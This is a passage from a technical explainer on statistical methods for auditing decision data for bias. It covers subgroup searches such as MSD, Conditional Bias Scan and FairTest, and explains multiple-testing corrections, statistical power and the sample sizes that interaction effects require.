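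Rass and Dallinger describe the score as a heuristic without a statistical foundation. It is not very informative for this rule, because the rule contributes the same 2 for every woman and the ranking therefore depends only on how much the other rules contribute. The women at the top of the list are not necessarily the most underpaid, and the rule may apply equally to hundreds more.

The score also hardly depends on the person's actual salary, which has only a small influence on the coefficients. If someone had falsified Anna's salary, her score would be almost the same. An analyst looking for altered labels would do better to compare the actual salaries in records that meet the rule's condition with what the model predicts without that rule.

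### The artificial salary table

Rass and Dallinger first checked their method on a table with several columns of random numbers and one column that fully determined the label. The rules based on random columns were not significant, while those that matched how the data were made were significant and had coefficients at least ten times as large. This test is useful for catching programming errors, but it is easier than working with real decisions, which are never determined so exactly by one field.

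Rass and Dallinger's main test used the artificial salary table mentioned earlier, in which women earn less because the script gave them less experience. Salaries also rise with grades and the university's reputation, and some hiring managers favour people recorded as neither male nor female. The program generated rules automatically, without any information about these biases.

The program found the managers' favouritism, an interaction between two fields that Rass and Dallinger had planted in the data. In Dallinger's sample output, the rule "if the hiring manager is B and gender is other, then salary is high" has a p-value that rounds to zero. Its support is 0.5 per cent, or 15 of the 2,987 records left after the program removed 13 outliers. The rule's priority score was 0.048 and the minimum was 0.04, so a slightly stricter setting would have discarded it before the test.

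The program also found the rule "if female, then low salary" significant. Rass and Dallinger count this as a success, since women in the table do earn less. But sex has no direct effect on salary in their script, and the regression also contained rules about experience, so the coefficient for sex should be zero once the regression accounts fully for experience.

One possible explanation is that the calculation stopped too early. LASSO programs improve the coefficients in many small steps, and Rass and Dallinger limited the run that found this rule to 1,000 steps. They report that the rule appeared more often when they stopped early, and suggest that this may be linked to overfitting, where a model adapts to accidents in the data. But the calculation may also have stopped before it separated the effects of sex and experience. Dallinger's sample run had not settled after 10,000 steps.

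The value of λ also matters. Rass and Dallinger sometimes got the direct rule about women and sometimes only a set of other rules that led to the same conclusion. The coefficient of the rule about manager B was 0.75 in their paper, with λ at 50, and 0.16 in Dallinger's sample output, with λ at 1, although other settings may also have differed. An analyst with real data would not know which λ gives the right list of rules, so she should repeat the analysis with several values and report all the results.

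Rass and Dallinger mention that rerunning the analysis with experience as the label would be a better way to find the planted bias. The program could then find the rule "if female, then low experience", which describes what the script did. The rule would not show whether the difference was unfair, but it would point the analyst to the right field.

The experiment does not show that the method works better than simpler ones. Comparing men's and women's average salaries would also have shown that women earn less, and Friedman and Popescu's rules might have found the favouritism, but Rass and Dallinger tested neither approach. Because they designed both the biases and the method, a more convincing test would use biases planted by someone else, including some that cancel out when each field is examined alone. Their university still lists only the first version of the paper, from March 2025.

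### Equal averages, different distributions

Rass and Dallinger also tried to hide a difference between men and women from ordinary tests. They replaced the men's salaries with random numbers from a Weibull distribution and everyone else's with random numbers from a gamma distribution. They chose distributions with the same mean and variance but different shapes, so a test that compares average salaries would not detect the difference.

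The paper lists eight of the rules about gender the program then produced. Only one, "if male, then medium salary", was significant at the 5 per cent level, with a coefficient of −0.0687 and a p-value of 0.0088. For eight tests, the common Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, so the rule fails even without counting the many other rules the program tested. Rass and Dallinger nevertheless see it as a sign of a difference that a standard test would have missed.

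The regression is not suited to finding such a difference, because it predicts the average salary for people with given field values, and the averages for men and women were designed to be equal. Suppose half the men earn 40,000 and half earn 60,000, while 80 per cent of the women earn 45,000 and 20 per cent earn 70,000. Both groups average 50,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The best coefficient for sex is zero, whether the rule's conclusion is "low", "medium" or "high" salary. The significant rule in the experiment could therefore be due to chance differences between the samples, or to a test that did not work properly. Rass and Dallinger note that the skewed salaries violate the assumptions of their regression.

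There are more direct ways to find a difference in shape. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each group that earns no more than a given amount, and uses the largest gap across all amounts. In the example, 50 per cent of the men and none of the women earn 40,000 or less, so the gap is 50 percentage points. With enough records, this test might also have found the difference that Rass and Dallinger planted. Another option is to replace the salary with a label for whether someone earns more than 55,000, as half of the men and a fifth of the women do. A regression predicting this label could detect the gap while controlling for other fields.

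### Same condition, different conclusions

Rass and Dallinger suggest looking for rules that contradict each other, because these might reveal flawed or biased decisions. After the experiment with equal averages, they found many contradictory pairs. But such pairs can also result from the way the program builds its columns.

Four of the eight rules were about men, with the conclusions "very low", "low", "medium" and "high" salary. Every man meets the condition fully and nobody else meets it at all, so the four columns are the same except for the number by which the program multiplies them. If the categories peaked at 20,000, 35,000, 50,000 and 65,000, the printed coefficients would together raise every man's predicted salary by about 2,500:

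−0.0231 × 20,000 − 0.0185 × 35,000 − 0.0687 × 50,000 + 0.1084 × 65,000 ≈ 2,500

A single rule, "if male, then medium salary", with a coefficient of 0.05 would have the same effect. The data do not determine how the 2,500 is divided among the four rules, so we cannot infer anything about men's salaries from the rules' different signs. When a condition is only partly met, the columns may be only nearly proportional, because the salary that represents a conclusion can shift with the membership value. The program can remove columns that depend on each other in this way, but that check is off in Dallinger's sample settings. The check for duplicates, which was on, looks for almost equal columns, not proportional ones.

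The wording of a rule can suggest the opposite of its effect. In Dallinger's sample output, the rule "if experience is very low, then salary is very low" has a coefficient of −0.198. Rass and Dallinger interpret a negative coefficient as a sign that the conclusion tends not to hold. On that reading, people with very little experience would tend not to have very low salaries, although the script made salaries rise with experience. The result makes sense if the negative coefficient lowers the predicted salary of people with very little experience. By the same reasoning, a positive coefficient for "if female, then low salary" would raise women's predicted salaries. To find out whether women earn less, an analyst has to add up the effects of all the rules that apply to women and compare the total with the total for men.

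The penalty may also lead to misleadingly worded rules. In the earlier example, a coefficient of −0.1 for "if woman, then low salary" lowers women's predicted salaries by 2,000. "If woman, then high salary" has the same effect with a coefficient of −0.025, because its column contains 80,000 instead of 20,000. Unless the program rescales the columns, LASSO will select the second rule, since its penalty is only a quarter as large.

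Some apparent contradictions reflect real patterns in the data. In the original salary table, Rass and Dallinger found one rule linking the third gender to medium salaries and another linking the combination of third gender and manager B to high salaries. These rules have different conditions, so their columns are not proportional. Together they describe what the script had produced, a general pattern with an exception for one manager.

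A recent method avoids the problem by not fixing a rule's conclusion in advance. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), each rule consists only of a condition, and training gives it positive or negative points for every possible class. The condition "woman and low experience" could get two points for "low salary" and minus one for "high salary", so the program would need only one column for it. The fuzzy categories initially depend on how many records fall into each part of the range, so a few extreme values cannot leave most categories almost empty. Training then adjusts the boundaries. The data therefore determine what "low" and "high" mean, whereas Rass and Dallinger want the analyst to decide this before she sees the records.

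## How can the worst-affected group be found without trying every combination?

Rule searches and rule-based regressions can return hundreds of findings, which an auditor then has to sort. She can instead have a program search only for the subgroup with the largest gap. Because it needs only the largest gap, the program can rule out most subgroups without examining them. Which subgroup it picks depends on how it measures the gap.

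### The largest difference in shares

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare two datasets. For every combination of protected traits, they take the subgroup's share of one dataset and subtract its share of the other. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, or MSD, is the largest such difference, ignoring the sign:

MSD = max |share of S in dataset 1 − share of S in dataset 2|, over all subgroups S

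An auditor could compare training data with a census to see whom the data under-represent. To examine decisions, she splits one table into approved and refused applicants. Bank B, which was harsh only on older women, approved 100 applicants and refused 100:

| Subgroup | Share of approved | Share of refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| People 50 or over | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
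| Men under 50 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Women 50 or over | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The MSD is 0.30, and the subgroup behind it is older women.

*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that does this calculation. The user names a table, its label and the protected fields, and the program returns a subgroup and the MSD. In their example, a classifier accepts the same proportion of every race and every age group but rejects all young people of an invented "Blue" race. The program finds this subgroup and reports an MSD of 0.111.

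That number means that young Blue people's share of the rejected is 11.1 percentage points higher than their share of the accepted. It does not measure their acceptance rate, which is zero. The toolkit's online guide, HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, confusingly describes the value as a gap between a subgroup and everyone else. At Bank B, for example, older women's approval rate was 40 points below that of all other applicants (20 against 60 per cent), but the MSD is 30 points.

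### Searching 5.8 billion subgroups

To find the subgroup, Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They first turn the traits into yes-or-no conditions, such as "woman" or "50 or over". For each condition j there is a switch uⱼ, which is 1 if the condition is part of the subgroup's definition and 0 if it is not. For each record i, a variable yᵢ shows whether the record belongs to the subgroup. Two constraints connect them, where xᵢⱼ is 1 if record i meets condition j:

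yᵢ ≤ 1 − uⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ), for every condition j

yᵢ ≥ 1 − Σⱼ uⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ)

Suppose the switches for "woman" and "50 or over" are on. A woman of 30 fails the age condition, so the upper constraint forces her yᵢ to 0. A woman of 60 meets both conditions, so the lower constraint forces her yᵢ to 1. The program searches for the switch settings that make the average of yᵢ differ most between the two datasets.

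The program saves time by calculating a limit on the difference for whole families of subgroups. Suppose the best subgroup it has found is older women at Bank B, with a difference of 30 points. If car-loan applicants make up 25 per cent of the refused and 20 per cent of the approved, no subgroup of car-loan applicants can differ by more than 25 points, so the program can discard them all. Solvers get tighter limits by temporarily allowing the switches to take values between 0 and 1. Once no remaining family can beat the best subgroup found, the program has proved that this subgroup has the largest difference.

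Němeček and colleagues tested this on ten tables of US census data from 2018. Five compared groups of Californians, such as people who earned more than $50,000 and people who earned less, and five compared pairs of states. The tables had between 13,837 and 378,817 records and up to 14 protected traits. The comparison of Hawaii and Maine had 5,772,124,799 possible subgroups, over 400,000 times the number of records. The researchers considered only subgroups with at least ten records and gave each run ten minutes. All but 13 of the 250 runs finished, and those 13 were on large tables with many traits. Two established rule-learning programs, which do not guarantee the best answer, found smaller differences.

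These experiments show that the search works, but most of the differences it found have little to do with bias. For example, the differences between Hawaii and Maine arise because the two states have different populations.

### How many records are enough?

The largest of billions of differences in a sample will usually be larger than the true one, because the search also picks up accidents. Němeček and colleagues proved a limit on the error in the opposite direction. With k yes-or-no traits and at least N records in each dataset, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ:

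true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4√((2k + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

The formula uses the number of traits rather than the number of subgroups. Each trait can be required, excluded or left open, so k traits define at most 3ᵏ subgroups, and each additional trait triples that maximum. The probability that any one subgroup's share is off by a given amount shrinks exponentially as the number of records, N, grows, so a fixed number of extra records makes up for each tripling. Going from 10 traits to 20 raises the maximum number of subgroups from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion, but keeping the same margin of error takes less than twice as many records.

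For most standard measures of the distance between two datasets, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of traits. One of them, total variation, adds up the differences in each full combination's share of the two datasets and halves the sum. Thirty yes-or-no traits have more than a billion full combinations. If people are spread evenly over them, two samples of 1,000 from the same population will rarely share a combination, and the total variation between them will be close to 1, its maximum. In the census experiments, estimates of total variation often changed by 0.3 as the samples grew. Another measure, Maximum Mean Discrepancy, was about as stable as the MSD, but it does not identify a subgroup. It also gave similar values, between 0.15 and 0.2, for two pairs of states whose MSDs were about 0.7 and 0.3.

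Even with linear growth, a small table may not be enough. With 10,000 records in each dataset, the margin at 95 per cent confidence for the 5.8 billion subgroups in the state comparisons is about 15 percentage points. The proof gives a loose bound, and a standard version of the same argument reduces it to about 7. The same reasoning limits how far the measured value can exceed the true one, so a difference of 30 points in such data would be real, but one of 5 points could be due to chance. The 2025 paper has no significance test for the cases in between.

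### What the largest share leaves out

A year later, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that the MSD always picks the same subgroup as the measure by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies a subgroup's share of the population, α, by its gap from the average rate, β. If p is the overall approval rate, a subgroup's difference in shares is

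α × β / (p(1 − p))

For the older women at Bank B, this gives 0.25 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30, as in the table. Since p is the same for every subgroup, both measures rank subgroups in the same order.

The MSD therefore has the same weakness with small subgroups, such as the minority applicants at the harsh branch in the earlier example. A subgroup with a fifth of all applicants and a gap of only 5 points would rank just ahead of them. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that neglecting small subgroups is a shortcoming, but consider it worthwhile to check every subgroup with enough records.

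The MSD also doesn't control for other variables, such as savings. Bank A treated men and women with the same savings alike, but women made up 40 per cent of approved applicants and 60 per cent of refused ones, so a search over protected traits would report a difference of 20 points for women. An analyst could add savings to the list of traits, but the search would then probably report people with low savings, who are not a protected group.

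### Comparing each subgroup with its counterpart

Conditional Bias Scan, a 2023 search method, addresses both problems by comparing members of a protected group with similar people outside it and scoring the evidence for a gap. Boxer and colleagues designed it to audit a model's predictions, but a simple version of the harsh branch shows how the score works.

The program first estimates how often each minority applicant would be refused if belonging to the minority made no difference. It bases this estimate on the other applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble minority applicants. An applicant with an 80 per cent probability of belonging to the minority, based on their file, gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one with a 20 per cent probability gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

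The program then asks how much better the actual refusals in a subgroup fit a changed set of odds than the expected ones. For yes-or-no decisions, the score is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [Iᵢ ln q − ln(1 − eᵢ + qeᵢ)]

The sum covers everyone in subgroup S. Iᵢ is 1 if the bank refused person i and 0 otherwise, eᵢ is the expected probability of refusal, and q is the factor by which the subgroup's odds of refusal differ from the expected odds.

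If the branch refuses 20 per cent of its other applicants, eᵢ is 0.20 for each of the 50 minority applicants. It refused 30 of them, so their odds of refusal were 1.5 instead of 0.25, the best q is 6, and the score is 19.1. All 1,000 minority applicants together score only 1.2, because 22 per cent were refused when 20 per cent were expected to be. A subgroup of five with three refusals has the same refusal rate as the branch's minority applicants but scores 1.9, because five people are weak evidence. If the branch refuses 60 per cent of all its applicants, eᵢ is 0.60 and the score is zero.

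A subgroup in this search can include several values of a field, such as three of ten branches, which is why ten fields with three values each produce the 282 million subgroups mentioned earlier. A forerunner by Zhang and Neill, *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), already used an approximate search to handle this many subgroups, but it did not compare the protected group with anyone outside it.

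Conditional Bias Scan starts with everyone in the protected group and improves one field at a time while holding the others fixed. If a field lists ten branches, they can form 1,023 sets, but the program has to score at most 19 of them. For any fixed q, the applicants at each branch either raise the total or lower it, so the best set contains exactly the branches that raise it. As q increases, each branch joins the set at most once and leaves it at most once, which gives at most 20 turning points and so 19 intervals. The program goes through the fields until nothing improves the score, then starts again from random subgroups. It can still miss the best subgroup, while the optimisation for the MSD is certain to find it if it runs to the end.

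Boxer and colleagues test significance by shuffling who belongs to the protected group and repeating the entire search many times, which accounts for the number of subgroups the program could have chosen.

### Risk scores for defendants

Boxer and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44 per cent of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 19 per cent of other defendants. The difference was statistically significant, but the search added little to what people already knew. The gap was similar for men and women together, at 42 and 20 per cent, and journalists at ProPublica had reported a large racial gap in 2016.

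Error rates can also differ between groups when the scores are not biased. If one group reoffends more often, even accurate risk estimates will lead a court to wrongly rate more of its members as high-risk. Boxer and colleagues ran simulations in which they changed only the rate of reoffending and planted no bias. The versions of the search that compare error rates still reported a subgroup, while those that compare people with similar risk scores mostly did not.

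One of those versions found a better example of a hidden pattern, which a check by age alone would have missed. Overall, defendants under 25 reoffended about as often as older defendants with similar COMPAS scores. But among men with no more than five previous offences, the older ones reoffended less often than younger ones with similar scores, so COMPAS overestimated the older men's risk.

In 100 partly artificial datasets with planted biases, all four versions of the method located the affected subgroup more accurately than two earlier tools, including one by Kearns and colleagues. However, the earlier tools are also used to correct models, and Boxer and colleagues had to adapt them for the comparison. The results also depend on good estimates of the expected rates. If the model used to estimate those rates leaves out an important control, the program will wrongly report the effect of the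 omission as bias.

Training data for a loan model usually contain the bank's decisions but not whether refused applicants would have repaid a loan. An auditor could compare decisions, as in the branch example, but could not check error rates. Boxer and colleagues did not test the method on raw decisions.

### A tree that looks for strong associations

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) builds a tree to avoid a full search. The program measures how strongly a protected trait is associated with an outcome, then splits the population by the field that makes this association strongest, on average, in the resulting parts. It repeats this within each part until no split produces a stronger association, it reaches a set number of splits, or the parts become too small, typically under 100 people. Because the program selects these subgroups for their strong associations, it tests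 them on separate records. It also corrects for the number of tests.

Tramèr and colleagues simulated a pricing scheme like that of Staples, an office-supplies retailer that gave online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. The scheme did not take income into account. They tested it on almost a million artificial customers created from census figures. Nationwide, 6 per cent of poorer customers and 6 per cent of richer ones paid the higher price. But among white Californians, 8 per cent of the poorer customers paid it and only 4 per cent of the richer ones. Among Black men in New York, the figures were 4 and 1 per cent.

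On census data, the tree found associations about as strong as those from a random selection of frequent combinations, while examining only a quarter to an eighth as many. But it can miss some patterns, because each split has to look useful by itself. Suppose a bank favours men among younger full-time and older part-time workers, and favours women equally strongly among younger part-time and older full-time workers. If the four groups are the same size, splitting by age or working hours alone shows no gap between men and women in either half, so the tree stops before it reaches the pattern, which an exhaustive search would find.

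More recent work still looks for subgroups that people can describe. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) reports that, in all its artificial tests, its method recovered planted differences between two populations more accurately than the alternatives.

### When nobody names the groups

All these methods need a list of protected traits. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier for its rule search, presents a method intended to work without one. PCA summarises a table using weighted sums that minimise the total error in reconstructing the original values. Because that total covers all records, the sums may describe a large group well and a small one badly.

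The study defines a group's loss as its reconstruction error with the shared sums minus its error with the best sums for that group alone. The program searches for the two groups whose average losses differ most. It starts with two small random sets, assigns the remaining records to them one by one, and then repeatedly moves single records to the other group if this widens the gap.

The researchers took 2,000 records from a table of 4,425 students with 36 fields and summarised them with nine sums. The program divided the students into groups of 1,258 and 742, with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46. The fields whose importance differed most between the groups were daytime or evening attendance, course of study, order of application and sex, in that order. In 24 of 30 runs, the rules for the better-summarised group included whether students had paid their tuition fees, while the rules for the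 other group never did. The researchers conclude that institutional factors matter more than personal traits.

These fields only loosely explain the split. Dividing students by attendance alone gave a gap of 1.14, and separating those with low grades and unpaid fees from everyone else gave a gap of 0.30. A large loss means that nine sums describe a group of students poorly, but it doesn't mean that the university treated them badly.

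Repeated runs also produced rather different groups. The study compares runs by Jaccard similarity, the number of records two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them. The scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.64, typically 0.55, and the researchers regard the runs as broadly consistent. But two random halves of the same table would score 0.33, and if the table were split at random twice into groups of the sizes above, the two larger groups would score 0.46. If the larger group held 71 per cent of the records, random splits would score 0.55. The study gives the group sizes for only one run, so the agreement could be modest or no better than chance.

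Another problem is that the researchers replaced each category with the graduation rate of the students in it, so the outcome influenced the split from the start. This matters most for fields with many categories, such as course of study. A field with only two, such as attendance, becomes zeros and ones anyway when the researchers rescale it.

The reported losses also do not fit their definition. PCA already gives the smallest possible total error for nine sums, so no other nine sums can reduce the loss of both groups at once. Yet the study reports that a correction reduced the losses of the two attendance groups from 2.20 and 1.06 to 0.13 each. The program may instead have used the formula in the description of the algorithm, which measures how far the two reconstructions are from each other rather than from the data. If so, 5.40 is not the extra error that the researchers set out to measure.

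Most importantly, they did not run the search on data without a pattern. They compared it with other ways of splitting the same table, which gave gaps of 4.66, 0.10 and 0.03, but this shows only that their program was better at making the gap large. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2015 that anyone free to choose arbitrary sets of people can put high-earning women and low-earning men together and obtain a perfect association between sex and income. For the same reason, a program that can move any student to either group will find a gap even in random numbers. Nobody can tell whether 5.40 is remarkable without knowing how large that gap would be.

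## How can a real pattern be told from chance?

The ninefold lift in the German credit data comes from a rule about 18 customers with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Two of the 18 had a bad credit rating, and they were the only ones in the group over 52. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that people with large savings usually got good ratings.

There are 153 ways to choose two people from 18. If the bank had assigned the two bad ratings at random, both would have gone to the older customers once in 153 times, which gives a p-value of 0.0065. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. The chi-squared test, a common approximation that needs larger numbers, gives 0.00002, about 300 times too small. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, recommend Fisher's test for rule searches because rules they had found with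 the chi-squared test sometimes did not hold in new data.

A p-value of 0.0065 would be fairly strong evidence if an analyst had suspected the bank of marking down older savers before she looked at the data, but this rule came from a search. With a minimum support of three records, the search produced 20 million rules about protected groups, and finding a rule supported by only two records requires a lower minimum. If each of 20 million rules had a 1 in 153 chance of looking this extreme by luck, about 130,000 of them would. Testing them all at the usual 5 per cent level could give up to a million false alarms, though the actual number would be lower because many small subgroups cannot reach a p-value of 0.05.

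### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 million rules, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0000000025. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole search is then at most 5 per cent, however much the rules overlap.

The drawback is that only very strong patterns pass. The rule about the two older savers would pass only if the analyst had tested no more than seven rules. About 30 per cent of customers in the German table had a bad rating, so in a search over 20 million rules, even a subgroup in which everyone had a bad rating would need at least 17 people to differ significantly from the rest of the table.

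The analyst can also divide the 5 per cent unequally among the subgroups. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a method that gives each level of complexity an equal share, then splits it among the rules at that level. In the earlier table of ten fields with three values each, 30 subgroups fix one field, 405 fix two, 3,240 fix three and 17,010 fix four. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for all 20,685 sets the threshold at 0.0000024. With equal shares for the four levels, the threshold for a subgroup that fixes two fields is 0.05 / (4 × 405) = 0.000031, 13 times as high, so patterns like the one at Bank B, which involved only sex and age, become easier to detect. For subgroups that fix four fields, the threshold falls to less than a third of the ordinary one.

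### Accepting some false alarms

An analyst who plans to investigate every flagged rule may accept a few false alarms if most of the rules reflect real patterns. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rules. To limit that rate to 5%, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a threshold of i × 0.05 / m. It then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and flags the corresponding rule and all those before it.

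Here is an invented example with ten rules:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Bonferroni keeps one rule and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. A version that works for any relationship between the tests divides every threshold by about ln(m) + 0.58, where m is the number of rules tested. For 20 million rules, the divisor is about 17.

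Overlapping rules can also make a low false discovery rate misleading, because one real pattern usually makes hundreds of similar rules significant. If 950 of 1,000 flagged rules describe the same group of older women in slightly different words, the other 50 can all be false while the false discovery rate is still 5 per cent. An analyst who merges the duplicates would then have one real finding and up to 50 false ones. When Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011) planted a single rule in artificial data for *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, so many related rules became significant that it was hard to define a false alarm.

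### Leaving out rules that could never pass

Suppose 20 people apply for a loan, half of them women, and the bank refuses four. The most extreme result is that all four are women, which would happen by chance 4.3 per cent of the time. If the analyst tests two rules and divides the 5 per cent threshold equally between them, each gets a threshold of 2.5 per cent, and the rule covering these applicants can never be significant. Because that rule cannot cause a false alarm, the analyst doesn't need to count it when dividing the 5 per cent. The statistician Robert Tarone turned this idea into a general correction in 1990, and rule-search programs now use it.

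For example, an analyst may have 1,000 rules, of which 980 describe so few people that their p-values cannot fall below 0.01. The other 20 could have much lower p-values. The Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. But only those 20 rules can pass a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so dividing by 20 is enough to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent. The resulting threshold is 50 times as high as the Bonferroni one.

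Excluding subgroups by their lowest possible p-value works only if that value depends on totals, such as the number of women and the number of refusals, and not on who was refused. It also excludes the smallest subgroups before anyone looks at their results. The two older savers, for example, would be excluded at any threshold below 1 in 153.

### Shuffling the labels

The corrections so far treat overlapping rules as if they were separate. Westfall and Young's method measures the effect of the overlap directly. The computer shuffles the decisions among the records, so that each applicant keeps her age, savings and job but gets somebody else's decision. Any pattern linking the fields to the decisions is now due to chance. The computer repeats the search on the shuffled table and records the lowest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, it takes the 50th smallest of these p-values as the threshold.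 Only about 5 per cent of the shuffled tables contain a rule that would pass it.

Liu and colleagues compared shuffling with the Bonferroni correction on the German credit data, using 13,064 rules that each covered at least 60 customers. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.0000038 and the shuffling threshold was 0.0000183, almost five times as high. In effect, the overlapping rules counted as about 2,700 separate tests.

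They also found that a high minimum confidence does not do the same job. The rules predicted a good rating, which 70 per cent of all customers had. With a minimum confidence of 85 per cent, 834 rules with p-values above 0.0001 would remain. Raising the minimum to 90 per cent would remove most of these, but it would also remove 247 rules with p-values below one in a million.

To see which method detects real patterns best, Liu and colleagues created 100 artificial tables, each with 2,000 records and one planted rule. The rule covered 400 records, 60 per cent of which had a particular label, compared with half of all records. Shuffling found the rule in almost every table, and the Bonferroni correction found it in 44. But shuffling was up to tens of times slower, even though the program listed the records that met each rule's condition only once, since shuffling the labels doesn't change them,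 and then just recounted the labels.

The 5 per cent guarantee can also fail when the table contains a strong real pattern. When the planted rule held for 70 per cent of its records, half the tables had at least one false alarm after shuffling, although the average was only about one per table. Liu and colleagues suggest that planting the rule had distorted the labels in the rest of the table.

An auditor also has to decide what to shuffle. Shuffling the decisions breaks their link with savings as well as with sex, so a rule about women with low savings may turn out significant only because savings affect the decisions. To test for bias, she should shuffle the protected trait among otherwise similar people, much as Conditional Bias Scan does.

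### Testing on other records

Another remedy is to search one half of the records for rules and test those rules on the other half. The search can be as wide as the analyst likes, because the second half played no part in choosing the rules. If she tests 20 rules on the second half, she needs to correct for 20 tests instead of 20 million.

The drawback of splitting the data is that each test uses only half of it. In Liu and colleagues' artificial tables, the planted rule with 400 records would typically have a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 in the full table, but about 1 in 500 in either half. Splitting found the rule less often than the other two methods, and Liu and colleagues advise against it. Hämäläinen and Webb view splitting more favourably because it sharply reduces the number of tests, but they warn that the result can depend on how the records happen to be divided. For example, if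 the two older savers ended up in different halves, neither half would contain both of the records that form the pattern.

Some methods use all the records both to find patterns and to test them, then correct for the selection. Suppose an analyst examines only gaps of more than two standard errors in a given direction. Chance produces such a gap 2.3 per cent of the time, and a gap of more than 2.5 standard errors 0.6 per cent of the time. So 27 per cent of the chance gaps she examines exceed 2.5 standard errors. A gap of 2.5 standard errors therefore has a corrected p-value of 0.27, compared with 0.006 in an ordinary test. The gap has to be just over three standard errors for the corrected p-value to reach 0.05.

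This calculation requires an exact selection procedure, so it would be hard to apply to the Italian funding study, whose researchers chose their subgroups partly by judgement. The de-biased LASSO avoids the problem by testing every rule, whether or not LASSO selected it, but the analyst then has to correct for all those tests.

### How many records does a gap need?

All these remedies reduce false alarms, but all except better data also make a real bias easier to miss. A test's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent.

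Suppose a bank approves about half of its applicants, and the approval rates of men and women differ by 10 percentage points. With n men and n women, the standard error of the gap is about √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. For a power of 80 per cent, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

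n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8² / 0.10² = 392

The analyst therefore needs about 390 men and 390 women. With only 50 of each, she would detect the gap about 17 per cent of the time. If the gap were 5 points instead of 10, she would need four times as many records.

Correcting for many tests increases the required sample size less than one might expect. For 20 million tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 6 standard errors instead of 1.96, and each group must have about 2,300 people, only six times as many as for a single test. That is still more than twice the number of people in the whole German table.

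### Why interactions need more data

An overall gap between men and women (a main effect) is easier to measure than a difference between the gaps for older and younger people (an interaction). The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as much data to estimate.

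The factor follows from the standard errors. Take a table of N records with equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The overall gap between men and women compares two averages of N/2 records each, so its standard error is

√(σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2)) = 2σ / √N

The interaction is the gap among older people minus the gap among younger people. It involves four averages of N/4 records each, and its standard error is

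√(4 × σ² / (N/4)) = 4σ / √N

With equal-sized groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap. If the interaction is also half the size of the overall gap, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the overall gap takes 4² = 16 times as many records. For example, if the gap is 12.5 points among older applicants and 7.5 among younger ones, the overall gap is 10 points and the interaction is 5. The total needed then rises from about 780 records to about 12,500.

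With the original 780 records, the interaction would be 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the test would detect it about one time in ten. An exam question in an earlier post with the same title (2018) was how many of 1,000 such studies would report a significant interaction, and the answer is about 100. Those 100 estimates would be at least 2.8 times the true size, because an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and about 4 per cent of them would point in the wrong direction.

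David Baranger's *Interaction analyses* (2019) says that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs only four times the sample, and that one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. This agrees with the calculation above because Baranger measures effects as correlations. On that scale, an interaction is half the main effect when the gap is, for example, 15 points among older people and 5 among younger ones. Those gaps differ by 10 points, which is as large as the average gap, so only the doubled standard error increases the sample needed, by a factor of four.

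The factor of 16 does not apply to every hidden pattern. At Bank B, the gap was 40 points among older applicants and zero among younger ones. The average gap was therefore 20 points and the interaction was 40, twice as large, so detecting the interaction takes no more records than detecting the average gap. In the earlier table of 400 applications, where biases in opposite directions cancelled out, the interaction is the only effect. The need for extra records is greatest when a bias affects everyone in a group but is moderately worse for some of them.

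### Small groups

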